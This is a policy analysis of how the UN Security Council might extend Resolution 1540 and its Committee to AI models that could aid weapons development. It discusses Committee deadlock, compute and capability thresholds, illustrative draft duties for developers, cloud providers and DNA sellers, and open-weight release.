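Two of the routes, and possibly a third, would depend on the 1540 Committee, whose mandate runs until 30 November 2032. The Council created the committee for two years in 2004, renewed it for two, three and then ten years, and after two short extensions gave it another ten in Resolution 2663. The second short extension, in February 2022, was for nine months, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022). The Russian Mission to the UN said that Russia, a co-sponsor of Resolution 1540, voted for that extension but was "disturbed" that the Council had again managed only a technical one.

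The ten-year renewal was also difficult. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022), Mexico, which chaired the Committee, proposed an annex setting out what the Committee's Group of Experts could do. Russia objected to the annex and to a paragraph on women's participation, and tabled a rival draft that only renewed the mandate. It withdrew this draft after Mexico dropped the annex and moved the paragraph to the preamble. The Council instead told the Committee to review its internal guidelines on the experts by April 2023. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) explains that three years after that deadline, the experts still could not act on a proposal if any Committee member objected.

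In 2025 the 1540 Committee failed to agree on its annual programme of work. Council members had been slow to allocate committee chairs, and the 1540 Committee elected Panama's ambassador as its chair only around the start of June, according to its activity log, *What's New?* (2025). In an interview in *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, a British diplomat said that six versions of the programme had failed. The Committee had failed to agree before. The UAE Mission to the UN once welcomed the adoption of a programme "after two years of stalemate".

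The governments involved blame one another. The United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee* summarises a Council meeting in August 2025 at which the American delegate accused Russia of keeping the experts away from conferences and training, especially events that Western countries sponsored or that covered sensitive topics such as synthetic pathogens. He said Russia had recently objected to an expert attending a forum on how states carry out the Biological Weapons Convention. He also accused China of preventing agreement on the 2025 programme by spreading a false account of how export controls affect trade.

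China's delegate spoke again to reject the accusation. He had already called for a non-discriminatory export control order and an end to restrictions on developing countries' peaceful use of technology. Russia's delegate said that delays in the Committee's work helped only those who wanted to undermine non-proliferation, but that the Committee had to stay strictly within its mandate. He thought it unacceptable to give the Committee powers of control and oversight, or to "artificially" bring in topics such as counter-terrorism, digital development and information security.

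Britain supported part of the American account. Quinn (2025), in *The United Kingdom reiterates its call for all States to fully implement*, told the Council that "unwarranted objections from some committee members" had kept experts from outreach events, but did not name the members. Russia does not seem to deny objecting, and defends its position as enforcing the mandate. The charge against China is harder to judge because China disputes it and it concerns China's motives in a private negotiation.

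The Committee still reached some agreements despite the deadlock. In September 2025, a month after this exchange, it adopted its first voluntary technical reference guide, on export controls, the subject on which the United States had accused China of obstruction. It also agreed on how to conduct its next comprehensive review. It approved its 2026 programme after a single draft, which the British diplomat attributed to experience and to "deliberately avoiding areas that could have led to disagreement". AI would almost certainly be one of those areas.

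The Committee is also understaffed. In mid-March 2026 it had no chair and only six of its nine expert posts were filled, according to Security Council Report. In June, UNODA's newsletter reported that vacancies remained and that UN staff cuts had slowed translation. An AI mandate would also require machine learning specialists, and the Committee was already struggling to fill its existing posts.

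### Guidance from the Committee

Before issuing guidance on AI, the Committee would have to decide whether Resolution 1540 already covers AI models, which depends mostly on the meaning of "related materials". The term includes listed technology, so a government that wanted AI covered could argue that a model's weights are technology and that a model able to help design a pathogen qualifies once it is on a list. Opponents could reply that control lists seldom if ever name such models, that one country's list cannot determine what every other country must control, and that states have never applied the term this way. The second reading fits present practice better, but it would be much weaker if a supplier group such as the Australia Group listed a class of models.

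The Committee could avoid the question by starting with paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540, which bans non-state actors from developing the weapons by any means. A guide could explain how prosecutors might apply that ban to someone who used a chatbot to develop a toxin or knowingly adapted a model for the purpose. A new row in the matrix could record whether a state has relevant rules on AI. The paragraphs on rapid scientific advances in Resolutions 2325 and 2663 give the Committee some authority for this.

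The export control guide is voluntary and the matrix only records what states have done, so neither a guide nor a new row in the matrix would oblige states to do anything. This route could clarify existing law but not require developers to test or secure their models.

It could also be slow. The Committee developed the export control guide under Resolution 2663 and adopted it nearly three years after that resolution. It last revised the matrix template in 2017, and in August 2025 South Korea asked it to consider whether the template still dealt adequately with new science and technology.

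The main risk is that the Committee would appear to be expanding its own mandate. Russia already suspects it of this, and an AI guide based on a contested reading of "related materials" would give Russia a plausible legal argument. Russia could respond by blocking more of the experts' ordinary work, such as training customs officers, which many governments value more than guidance on AI.

Some of the preparatory work is taking place outside the Committee. *1540 TechHorizon Launched*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes a meeting in London in September 2025 at which British academics and officials began a joint project on Resolution 1540 and new technology, including AI. Contributors to a planned publication discussed their proposals the following June. UNICRI, a UN research institute on crime and justice, says it has devoted an issue of its journal, the *1540 Compass*,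 to critical technologies, including AI. UNODA has also sought funding for an AI tool that would help officials identify controlled goods. These projects don't need the Committee's consensus and could produce a draft guide for it to consider, but they cannot interpret the resolution on the Council's behalf.

### A follow-up resolution within the 1540 framework

In a follow-up resolution, the Council could decide that "related materials" includes models with a covered capability, which would settle the argument about the term. It could also do less and only confirm that the ban in paragraph 2 applies when someone uses AI. Either way, it would add to an instrument that governments already know. By March 2026, 157 states had named officials as contact points for Resolution 1540, and many have laws to which they could add a clause on AI. An AI mandate could use the same contacts and committee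 from its first day.

Opponents of this route worry that it would reopen a bargain that took years to settle. The existing duties are fairly safe because they stay in force if a new draft fails, but the terms on which the Committee works would be easier to weaken. Russia could ask for tighter control of the Committee's experts in return for its vote, and China could ask for language against export restrictions. Pakistan could revive its proposal for an open-ended UN working group on access to technology and suppliers' refusals to sell. The sponsors might then get a sentence on AI but be left with a weaker Committee to follow it up.

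The sponsors of an AI draft would at least be bargaining from a safer position than Mexico did in 2022, when the Committee's mandate was about to expire and Russia could threaten its survival by refusing to agree. Until 2032, the sponsors can withdraw their draft if other members demand too much, and the Committee will carry on as before. But for the same reason, a government that dislikes the draft can let it stall.

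A few months would be fast for this route, because members would have to negotiate AI provisions almost from the beginning. The 2022 negotiation took sixteen days from Mexico's first draft to the vote, but members had already spent more than two months arguing about many of the same points in the Committee's review.

Resolution 1540 is also poorly suited to some of the duties that advocates want. Its controls cover items that someone makes, stores or ships, and it has no close equivalent to a requirement to test a model before release. The Council could add such a requirement, but that would attach a new mandate to the old one and cause most of the disagreements that a separate text would.

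### A separate resolution with its own committee

A separate resolution would let the drafters start from how companies develop and release AI. They could write duties for developers, define the covered capability in technical terms, and require the Council to update the definition regularly. The new committee could recruit experts in model testing, who would not have to compete with nuclear export experts for posts. A failed negotiation would also do less damage, since the terms of the 1540 Committee would not have been up for negotiation.

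But the sponsors would have to win new agreement on almost everything, including whether the Council should legislate on AI at all. This could well take years, as Nicolini warns, because they would have no treaty definitions to borrow.

A new committee would also face the delays that have held up the 1540 Committee. It would need a chair, and Council members have had trouble allocating the existing committee chairs. It would also need experts and translators at a time when the UN is cutting staff. If it worked by consensus, as the 1540 Committee does, one member could block its programme too.

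Some duplication seems unavoidable, because both committees would ask whether a state bans private work on biological weapons and controls exports of sensitive technology, often putting these questions to the same few officials. The committees could also disagree about borderline cases, such as software that designs toxins and runs the laboratory equipment to make them. The Council could reduce the overlap by putting the duties in a separate resolution and asking the 1540 Committee to monitor them. This would save money, but the existing deadlock would then affect the new duties too.

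A separate committee is worth creating only if the Council is ready to place real duties on AI developers. A resolution that merely confirms that existing weapons bans apply when someone uses AI would add too little to the law to justify one.

### A non-binding text first

The Council could begin with a presidential statement recognising the danger, or with a resolution calling on states to apply their weapons laws to the misuse of AI. Either text could ask the 1540 Committee or outside scientists to report on the danger, which would give governments better evidence before considering binding duties.

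The 1992 presidential statement on the spread of WMD technology is a precedent, but binding rules followed only twelve years later, in Resolution 1540. Nothing suggests that a statement on AI would lead to binding law any sooner unless some event pushed governments to act.

The main danger in this route is that a weak sentence on AI could be copied into later binding texts as easily as a good one, because diplomats reuse wording that everyone has already accepted. Much of Resolution 2663 consists of such "agreed language" from earlier resolutions, according to Security Council Report. Governments that opposed anything stronger would point out that the Council had already agreed on the weak wording. The sponsors would do well to refuse a statement that mentions AI only among the benefits and risks of new technology.

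### Whether the 2027 review is a realistic opening

Under Resolution 2663, the Committee must complete a comprehensive review by December 2027 of how states implement Resolution 1540. The review has to include open consultations, so governments outside the Council could comment on AI before anyone drafts a rule. That would partly address the complaint states made about consultation in 2004.

Sponsors can take some encouragement from an earlier mid-term review. The 1540 Committee's *2016 Comprehensive Review of the status of implementation of resolution 1540* records that the Council had asked for one before December 2016. On 15 December 2016, the Council adopted Resolution 2325, which includes a paragraph on rapid advances in science and technology. Sponsors could aim for the same sequence in 2027, with a recommendation on AI followed by a short resolution. Several states have already raised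 the subject in debates on the Committee's work. The United Arab Emirates warned that non-state actors could misuse AI to acquire WMD, and Algeria said in August 2025 that AI was among the advances intensifying the threat.

The 2022 review is less encouraging. Security Council Report found that members argued over how to refer to new and emerging technologies, and that Russia was particularly active in trying to weaken the Committee's report. The Committee negotiated intensely for more than two months after first considering a draft, and the recommendations it agreed on were "fairly general". A report in 2027 would need the same consensus, and the Committee has been getting its programmes adopted by leaving out contested subjects.

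The timetable is also tight. By March 2026 the Committee had begun updating the matrices for the review and had asked states to send new information by the end of May. A new row on AI would probably come too late for this round, so the experts would have little systematic information on which states have rules for AI. Sponsors could still ask governments to describe those rules in the open consultations, but they would need to circulate a proposal by about the middle of 2027 to leave time for translation and negotiation.

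The review could realistically produce a recommendation that states consider AI when they update their weapons laws, and perhaps a decision to revise the matrix template. It is unlikely to produce binding duties on developers, because the Committee cannot impose them and the Council does not need to adopt a resolution when the review ends, as the Committee's mandate runs to 2032. Council members will be under more pressure to agree at the 2032 renewal, because the Committee would lapse without a new resolution. But waiting until then would leave the question of binding duties open for five more years while developers release new models every few months.

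## Drafting the duties and the covered capabilities

The seven paragraphs below illustrate a mandate with real duties for AI developers. They were drafted for this reference, and no government has proposed them. They borrow wording from Resolution 1540 where it fits. Each paragraph has to specify who must act, what they must do or avoid, whether their knowledge or intent matters, and who is exempt.

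The term "non-state actor", borrowed from Resolution 1540, means someone acting without a state's lawful authority, so an AI developer with a government licence could argue that the term doesn't cover it. The draft's first paragraph uses the term for the offender, but the other paragraphs explicitly place their duties on developers, hosts and sellers.

### The criminal offence

> 1. *Decides* that all States shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws that make it a crime for any non-State actor (a) to use an AI system with the intention of developing, making, acquiring or using a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or (b) to supply an AI system, or help someone use one, knowing that the person has that intention;

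This stays close to paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540, which already covers such misuse of AI, so part (a) adds little. Part (b) adds more, because under existing laws a prosecutor might have to argue about whether providing access to a chatbot counts as assistance.

Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 does not specify what an accomplice must know, which leaves this to national law. That would be risky for AI, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can be nearly certain that a few of them have terrible intentions, and that knowledge alone should not make its staff criminals. Part (b) therefore covers only a supplier who knows that a particular person has such intentions. A stricter version would add recklessness, meaning that the supplier saw a serious risk and went ahead anyway. It would cover a firm that ignored repeated warnings about one customer, but it might also cover anyone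 who publishes an open-weight model.

Honest users need no separate exception because they lack the intention. The same is true of a tester who asks a model for weapon instructions to see whether it refuses.

### Duties on developers

> 2. *Decides also* that all States shall require developers of the AI models described in the annex to test each model for covered capabilities before making it available to others, and to apply safeguards that keep non-State actors from using any covered capability that the tests find;

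A developer that skips the test breaks this rule whatever its motives. A company that only builds a product on someone else's tested model would be exempt unless it changed the model materially. States could punish a breach with a fine, since paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540 already allows civil penalties for breaches of export controls. But paragraph 3 does not require manufacturers to find out whether a new product is dangerous.

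The European Union already has such a rule in Article 55 of its AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and mitigate the risks and evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires them to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in every case and to keep adding safeguards until the risk is acceptable. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, changing the model's behaviour and giving access in stages, according to the law firm BCLP.

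California's law, SB 53, gives developers more discretion. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own safety frameworks (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, objects that the law does not require developers to mitigate the risk at all. That is slightly too strong, because the framework must describe how the developer applies mitigations, and the developer must then follow it. But developers choose their own danger thresholds, so a weak framework would be lawful. The illustrative paragraph follows the European approach.

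Both the test and the safeguards depend on a definition:

> "Covered capability" means an ability of an AI model that materially raises a person's chance of making or using a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon above what it would be without AI models.

SB 53 refers instead to "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing such a weapon. It excludes information that a user could find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks). California was right to leave other models out of the comparison, because otherwise one developer's careless release would give every later developer an excuse. The exclusion is less suitable for a model that corrects a user's mistakes, because that help can be considerable even if each fact is public. The illustrative definition covers that case but is harder to test. Trials of uplift, meaning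 how much a model adds to what a user could do without it, have so far been too small to settle much.

> 3. *Decides further* that all States shall require anyone who holds the weights of a model with a covered capability to protect them against theft and unauthorised copying, and shall make the deliberate theft of such weights a crime;

The duty to secure models adapts paragraphs 3(a) and (b) of Resolution 1540, which require states to secure and physically protect sensitive items. It applies to developers, cloud hosts and research partners. A holder can breach it through carelessness, without the intent that theft requires. The Council should exempt any model that is no more dangerous than one anyone can already download, because guarding it would achieve nothing. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, whereas SB 53 requires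 large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights.

### Duties on cloud providers and DNA sellers

> 4. *Decides* that all States shall require companies that rent out computing power to identify customers who rent enough to train a model described in the annex, to keep records of those customers, and to refuse service to any customer they know to be committing an offence under paragraph 1;

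This provision adapts the end-user checks in paragraph 3(d) of Resolution 1540, which also requires states to control services that support a sensitive export. Providers must check customers' identities whether or not they suspect misuse, but they have to refuse service only if they know of it. Small customers are exempt, and providers do not have to read anyone's files.

The paragraph would mainly affect people who train models, because running a model takes far less computing power. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of what governments could regulate after training, finds that every existing regime attaches its duties to training compute and none attaches any to inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it. The Council could extend the identity check to customers who run models on a very large scale. That still would not cover a small group running a published model on a few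 rented chips, and a rule strict enough to cover such a group would also cover an enormous number of ordinary businesses.

> 5. *Decides* that all States shall require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and of machines that make them, to check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, to verify their customers, and to refuse and report orders that have no legitimate explanation;

Companies make DNA to order from a sequence file that the customer sends. Someone who used AI to design a dangerous organism would still have to turn the design into physical material, and a DNA seller might notice. Sellers must screen every order, whether or not they suspect anything. A laboratory with a documented reason to work with a listed sequence could still buy it. Companies that sell DNA synthesis machines can verify only the buyer, so the machines themselves would need to screen what people make with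 them.

The duty to screen DNA orders fits Resolution 1540 best, because DNA is a physical item that a seller ships to a customer. It would also help no matter which AI model the customer had used, or whether AI had provided any uplift. But screening could miss a toxin that an AI tool had redesigned so that its sequence no longer resembled the listed one, or an order that a buyer had split among several sellers. It also does nothing about chemical or nuclear weapons, for which states have to rely on their existing controls on precursors and nuclear material.

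### Incident reports and peaceful research

> 6. *Decides* that all States shall require the companies covered by paragraphs 2 to 5 to report serious incidents to a national authority, within 24 hours of discovering an imminent danger to life and within 15 days otherwise, and *calls upon* States to warn any other State that an incident endangers;

Resolution 1540 has no equivalent duty for companies to report incidents, because it only calls on governments to report to a committee. The reporting deadlines come from SB 53. In Europe, a developer must report without undue delay, and BCLP mentions a two-day limit for certain serious incidents. The reporting period starts when the company discovers the incident, so a company is not at fault for missing something it could not reasonably have seen. In any public version of a report, companies could omit technical details that would help an attacker.

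The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. With a biological weapon, a report made after people have been hurt could come far too late. A mandate should also cover thefts of weights and credible attempts to use a model for a weapon, even when nobody has been harmed.

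> 7. *Decides* that States shall apply these measures in a way that preserves peaceful research, medicine and the safety testing of AI models, including through supervised access to covered capabilities, and that nothing in this resolution justifies refusing access to AI systems that have no covered capability;

Here the text follows the form of paragraph 5 of Resolution 1540, which protects existing treaty rights. It also makes binding an assurance on peaceful cooperation that in 2004 appeared only in the preamble. A complete exemption for research would be a mistake, because anyone can claim to be a researcher, and the 2004 preamble itself warns against using peaceful goals "as a cover for proliferation". Someone therefore has to decide which scientists may use a covered capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that company frameworks and compute thresholds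 set developers' duties as capability rises, but provide little guidance on who may obtain that capability afterwards. National authorities could recognise institutions that already have permission to handle dangerous pathogens. The text would also need clauses on privacy and free expression.

### Coverage by training compute

The annex has to identify the models that developers must test. Most existing laws do this by training compute, the number of basic calculations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has the "high impact capabilities" that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. California's threshold is ten times as high, at 10²⁶, and includes fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, also used 10²⁶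 for its reporting duty.

The main advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training begins. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends it as an objective, if indirect, proxy for risk. A compute threshold also spares most companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few firms could carry out training runs above such a threshold, and only once or twice a year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, accepts thresholds as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. It adds that most risks vary continuously, so any line is partly arbitrary.

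A compute threshold goes out of date because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that first needed 10²⁶ operations will need only 10²⁵ after ln 10 / ln *r* years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years |
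| 6 times | 1.3 years |
| 10 times | 1 year |
| 60 times | About 7 months |

If the computation needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 4 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, the developer would need only about 5 × 10²³.

Nobody knows the true rate with much precision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate from 231 language models that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Across that interval, a tenfold fall could take from 1.2 to 4 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of about 2 to 6 times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), which collects several estimates, gives 3 to 60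 times. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), direct comparisons between models gave 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable.

Small developers may also benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its extrapolated gains to two innovations that save more compute the larger the model is. If so, part of the measured progress comes from using more compute, and a group with little hardware would see less of it. These figures also all describe general performance. The compute a model needs to help with a pathogen might fall faster or more slowly than the compute it needs to answer ordinary questions.

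Over time, a fixed threshold would also cover a growing number of harmless models, while missing some dangerous ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute at about 5 times a year for the largest models. At that rate, a company would go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 1.4 years, so the threshold would come to include many models that are no longer exceptional.

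Developers can also avoid the threshold without secrecy. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques from earlier research: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model after training, and letting it compute for longer during use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the existing regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves.

The European Commission has to amend its thresholds when algorithmic improvements make this necessary, and a California agency must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from January 2027. The Security Council could not easily copy these arrangements, because a single veto or committee objection could block a change. It could instead make the threshold fall automatically by a factor of three each year. A threshold of 10²⁶ would then fall to about 10²⁴ after four years, which would be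 badly wrong if algorithms had actually improved by a factor of 2 or 10 each year.

There is also no agreed compute threshold to start from. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which specify compute thresholds. Among those that set a threshold for licensing or monitoring to begin, the figure ranges from 10²² to 10²⁵ operations, a thousandfold difference.

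### Coverage by tested capability

Testing a model for dangerous abilities avoids most of these problems. Efficiency gains do not matter if the developer must show what the model can do, however much compute was used to train it. The EU also allows this approach, because the Commission can classify a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk on the basis of its capabilities.

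A developer cannot know whether the duty to test applies until it has tested. Making every university project prove that it is harmless would be absurd, so some simpler sign has to show which models need testing. Tests also miss unknown kinds of failure, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which suggests using them to adjust the compute threshold over time. A precise public test for weapons assistance could also guide someone who wanted to build the weapon, so governments would have to keep parts of it secret.

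Another approach is to compare a model with its rivals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition updates itself, so the Security Council, which moves slowly, would not have to keep revising it. But it is a poor fit for weapons, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen this year will be just as able to do so in two years, when newer systems have overtaken it and it no longer counts as frontier AI.

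### Coverage by type of tool

*Frontier AI Auditing* also recognises that some systems trained on specialised data may have dangerous abilities while scoring poorly on general benchmarks. Biological models, for example, learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They may be useless for writing an email but good at predicting how a change to a virus would affect it. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

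A list could name such tools directly, for example models that design or modify pathogens and toxins, models that plan how to make highly toxic chemicals, and software agents that run laboratory equipment on their own. Export controls already work this way. Nicolini notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on dual-use goods, lists a type of software. Resolution 1540 also relies on lists for its "related materials", but the 1540 Committee neither endorses nor requires any particular list, according to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*. The same approach to AI would leave each government to decide the central question of which tools to cover.

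Lists of covered tools are easy to understand, but a developer can avoid them by describing its product differently or by adding a listed function to a general product. They would also affect university laboratories that use the same tools to design vaccines. A list of biological tools would omit the general chatbots that caused much of the alarm.

None of the three methods is good enough alone, but they can do different jobs. Compute and the list can decide who has to test, and the test result can decide who has to apply safeguards. The annex might read:

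> The duty to test applies to (a) general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning; (b) models of the listed types trained mainly on biological or chemical data; and (c) any other model, if its developer or a national authority has good reason to believe it has a covered capability.

The lower number in (a) matches European law, so companies that sell there already have to track whether they reach it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the lower threshold would last about two years longer than 10²⁶ before developers could reproduce the same dangerous capability below it. Part (c) keeps the annex useful after that, though it relies on somebody noticing. The United States would probably prefer 10²⁶. The sponsors could concede the threshold more easily than (b) or (c), because the biggest developers exceed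 both numbers and the choice only affects how many smaller ones must test.

### The phrase "appropriate effective"

The illustrative text keeps the words "appropriate effective" in its first paragraph because they helped to win agreement in 2004 by leaving the standard to each state. The 1540 Committee still described the goal as measures "appropriate and effective to their national circumstances" in 2011 (UN Security Council, 2011). The Committee's experts divided the resolution's few lines of duties into a matrix of 382 fields for each state, according to the International Peace Institute's *Guide to UN Counterterrorism* (2012).

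This flexibility does limited harm for a criminal offence, because most countries have a fairly similar idea of what it means to punish someone for making a weapon. They agree less on what it means to test an AI model. One state could copy California's SB 53, which lets a company set its own thresholds, and another could copy the EU AI Act, which does not leave the matter to the company alone. Both could reasonably call their laws appropriate and effective. A third state could accept a one-page declaration from the developer and so become the safe haven that the mandate was supposed to remove.

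"Appropriate" need not be such a weak word. In the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, in a copy dated by the European Commission (2025), signatories accept that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. So the same adjective can carry a demanding standard if the drafters attach one. The Council could attach a shorter minimum to paragraph 2:

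> Such testing shall include attempts by qualified people, independent of the team that built the model, to get its help with each type of weapon. The developer shall keep the results for inspection by the national authority.

This sets a minimum standard without telling governments which agency to create or which penalties to impose. Countries with no large developers would have little to do beyond passing the law, and they could accept test results from a state that has the necessary laboratories. It would still be harder to agree on than the bare phrase. American diplomats would recognise it as the kind of rule on AI companies that they oppose, and states that planned to do very little would prefer the bare phrase because it is vague.

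### Open-weight release

The hardest drafting choice is what to do about a developer that wants to publish the weights of a model with a covered capability. Paragraph 2 tells it to apply safeguards, and anyone who downloads the weights may be able to remove them. A strict version would add this sentence:

> States shall not allow a developer to publish the weights of a model with a covered capability unless tests show that its safeguards withstand the changes a non-State actor could realistically make.

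Supporters of such a rule can argue that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A company can fix a flaw in a model it hosts or close a user's account, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. It would also make little sense for a mandate to make companies guard weights against thieves but let them give the same weights away.

Opponents also have good arguments. Besides burdening universities, small firms and poorer countries, a restriction would stop outside researchers from examining the weights for faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. It would protect the market position of companies that sell access to closed models, and it would not affect models already in circulation. A government could also label a foreign competitor's safe product "covered" to keep it out of the market.

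Existing law takes a middle position. The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Their developers must test for and mitigate risks just as developers of closed models do, though it is unclear how they can mitigate a risk after giving up control of the model. Under SB 53, making a model available for copying or modification counts as deployment, so the developer must publish a transparency report, but the law does not forbid the release.

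Neither law deals well with people who remove a model's safeguards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. They must have used more than a third of the original training compute, with an adjustment for models with systemic risk, as the accounting firm BDO explains in *Navigating the AI Act*. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that means more than 3 × 10²⁵, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. California's definition of a frontier developer has a similar gap, because it covers only someone who used, or meant to use, the full amount of computing power. Paragraph 1 of the illustrative text would not help much either, since a hobbyist who publishes an unrestricted version may not know of any particular terrorist. Closing the gap would require a separate offence of deliberately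 removing weapons safeguards and distributing the result, with an exception for safety researchers who keep the modified model to themselves.

On balance, the strict sentence is defensible for biological weapons, because the harm could be very large and nobody can undo a release. But that holds only if "covered capability" stays narrow and people outside the company do the testing. If officials applied the term to any model that answers advanced biology questions, the opponents would be right. Developers could still publish under the strict sentence by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. This should be harder to reverse than teaching a model to refuse, although a skilled user with the right data could train some of that knowledge back in.

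China would probably resist even this version. A weaker alternative would require a developer to offer the model only as a hosted service for perhaps six months before publishing the weights, so that outsiders had time to find problems. This would protect against abilities the developer had overlooked, but would not stop a developer from releasing a model that everyone knew was dangerous.

### A case across four states

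Suppose a company in state A develops a general-purpose model, a cloud provider in state B hosts it, a person in state C uses it to help plan a biological weapon, and a company in state D sells synthetic DNA. All four states have passed the laws the illustrative text requires.

| State | Who has the duty | Main duties | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer | Test the model, apply safeguards, protect the weights, report incidents | The tests miss the capability, or the user gets round the safeguards |
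| B | Cloud provider | Identify the developer as a large customer, protect stored weights | The provider never deals with the user |
| C | User | Not to use AI to make a weapon | The police have not heard of the user |
| D | DNA seller | Screen the order, verify the customer, report a suspicious request | The sequence matches nothing on the list, or the user splits the order |

The user is the only one who intends harm and may be the only one who commits a crime. If the developer tested its model properly and the seller screened the order, neither has broken the law, even if both failed to stop the user.

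The most serious gap is between the companies. The developer in A may see a worrying series of questions from an account in C, and the seller in D may see an odd order from the same person. Each signal might look harmless alone. Both companies can report to their own governments, but paragraph 6 only "calls upon" A and D to warn C, so C, which can arrest the user, may never receive either report. The Council could replace "calls upon" with "decides" for credible attempts to make a weapon. Governments would resist, because such warnings can reveal how they gather intelligence, and some would not trust C with them.

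The problem is worse if the developer has published the weights, because the user can then download the model, remove the safeguards and run it privately. The companies in A and B see nothing, and protection depends on the DNA seller in D and the police in C.

If D has not passed its law, the seller can ship the order without checking it. D is in breach of the resolution, but the seller has broken no rule that applies to it, because the Council's orders bind states and reach companies only through national law. The user would therefore have good reason to choose a seller in D. Even if A and B had carried out their duties perfectly, C would be relying on its customs officers to recognise a small tube of DNA in the post.

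## Quick adoption and slow national implementation

In the last example, the person planning a biological weapon could buy unscreened DNA from state D because D had not passed its law. Resolution 1540 is more than twenty years old, long enough to see how late states can be in passing such laws. The Council itself acted much faster.

### The speed of adoption

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 only 17 days after the attacks of September 2001. Resolution 1540 took about seven months, counting from President Bush's speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2003.

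The closest comparable treaty is the nuclear terrorism convention, which requires its parties to punish people who possess or use radioactive material or nuclear devices intending to cause serious harm. Russia submitted a draft in 1997, the General Assembly adopted the convention in April 2005, and it entered into force in July 2007, after 22 states had ratified it. The treaty took about ten years to bind its first parties, whereas the Council took seven months to bind every UN member through Resolution 1540.

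The comparison is a little unfair to the treaty. Governments often change their laws before they ratify, so they spent some of those ten years on national work that would come after the vote under a Council mandate. Negotiators also argued for years about whether the convention should cover states' armed forces, a question that Resolution 1540 largely avoids by dealing with non-state actors.

### From the resolution to the courtroom

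After the vote, a government's mission in New York sends the resolution to its foreign ministry. The ministry does not usually run laboratories, customs posts or export licensing, so it has to find someone else to take charge. The Stimson Center lists trade, finance, science and health officials among those who share the work. Many states have named a contact point for the resolution. A survey of the contact points of 105 states got 34 replies, and many of those who replied had difficulty with reporting and were unclear about their role.

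The ministry that takes charge then has to draft a bill. Small governments face overlapping demands from treaties, other UN resolutions and export control groups, and the Stimson Center finds that they struggle to decide what to do first. All parts of Resolution 1540 officially have equal weight, and the 1540 Committee's experts have no mandate to advise a state on which risks to tackle first. Parliament is also unlikely to prioritise a bill on weapons that the country has never owned.

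Applying a law takes money for staff and equipment. The *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016) shows that many states stop at legislation. Between 176 and 179 states had border-control laws covering nuclear, chemical or biological materials, but only 99 had recorded technical support for border officials dealing with nuclear materials, such as radiation scanners, and only 75 for biological materials.

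Prosecution comes last, and a country may go decades without a case. A lack of convictions could mean either that nobody tried to build a weapon or that the police never looked.

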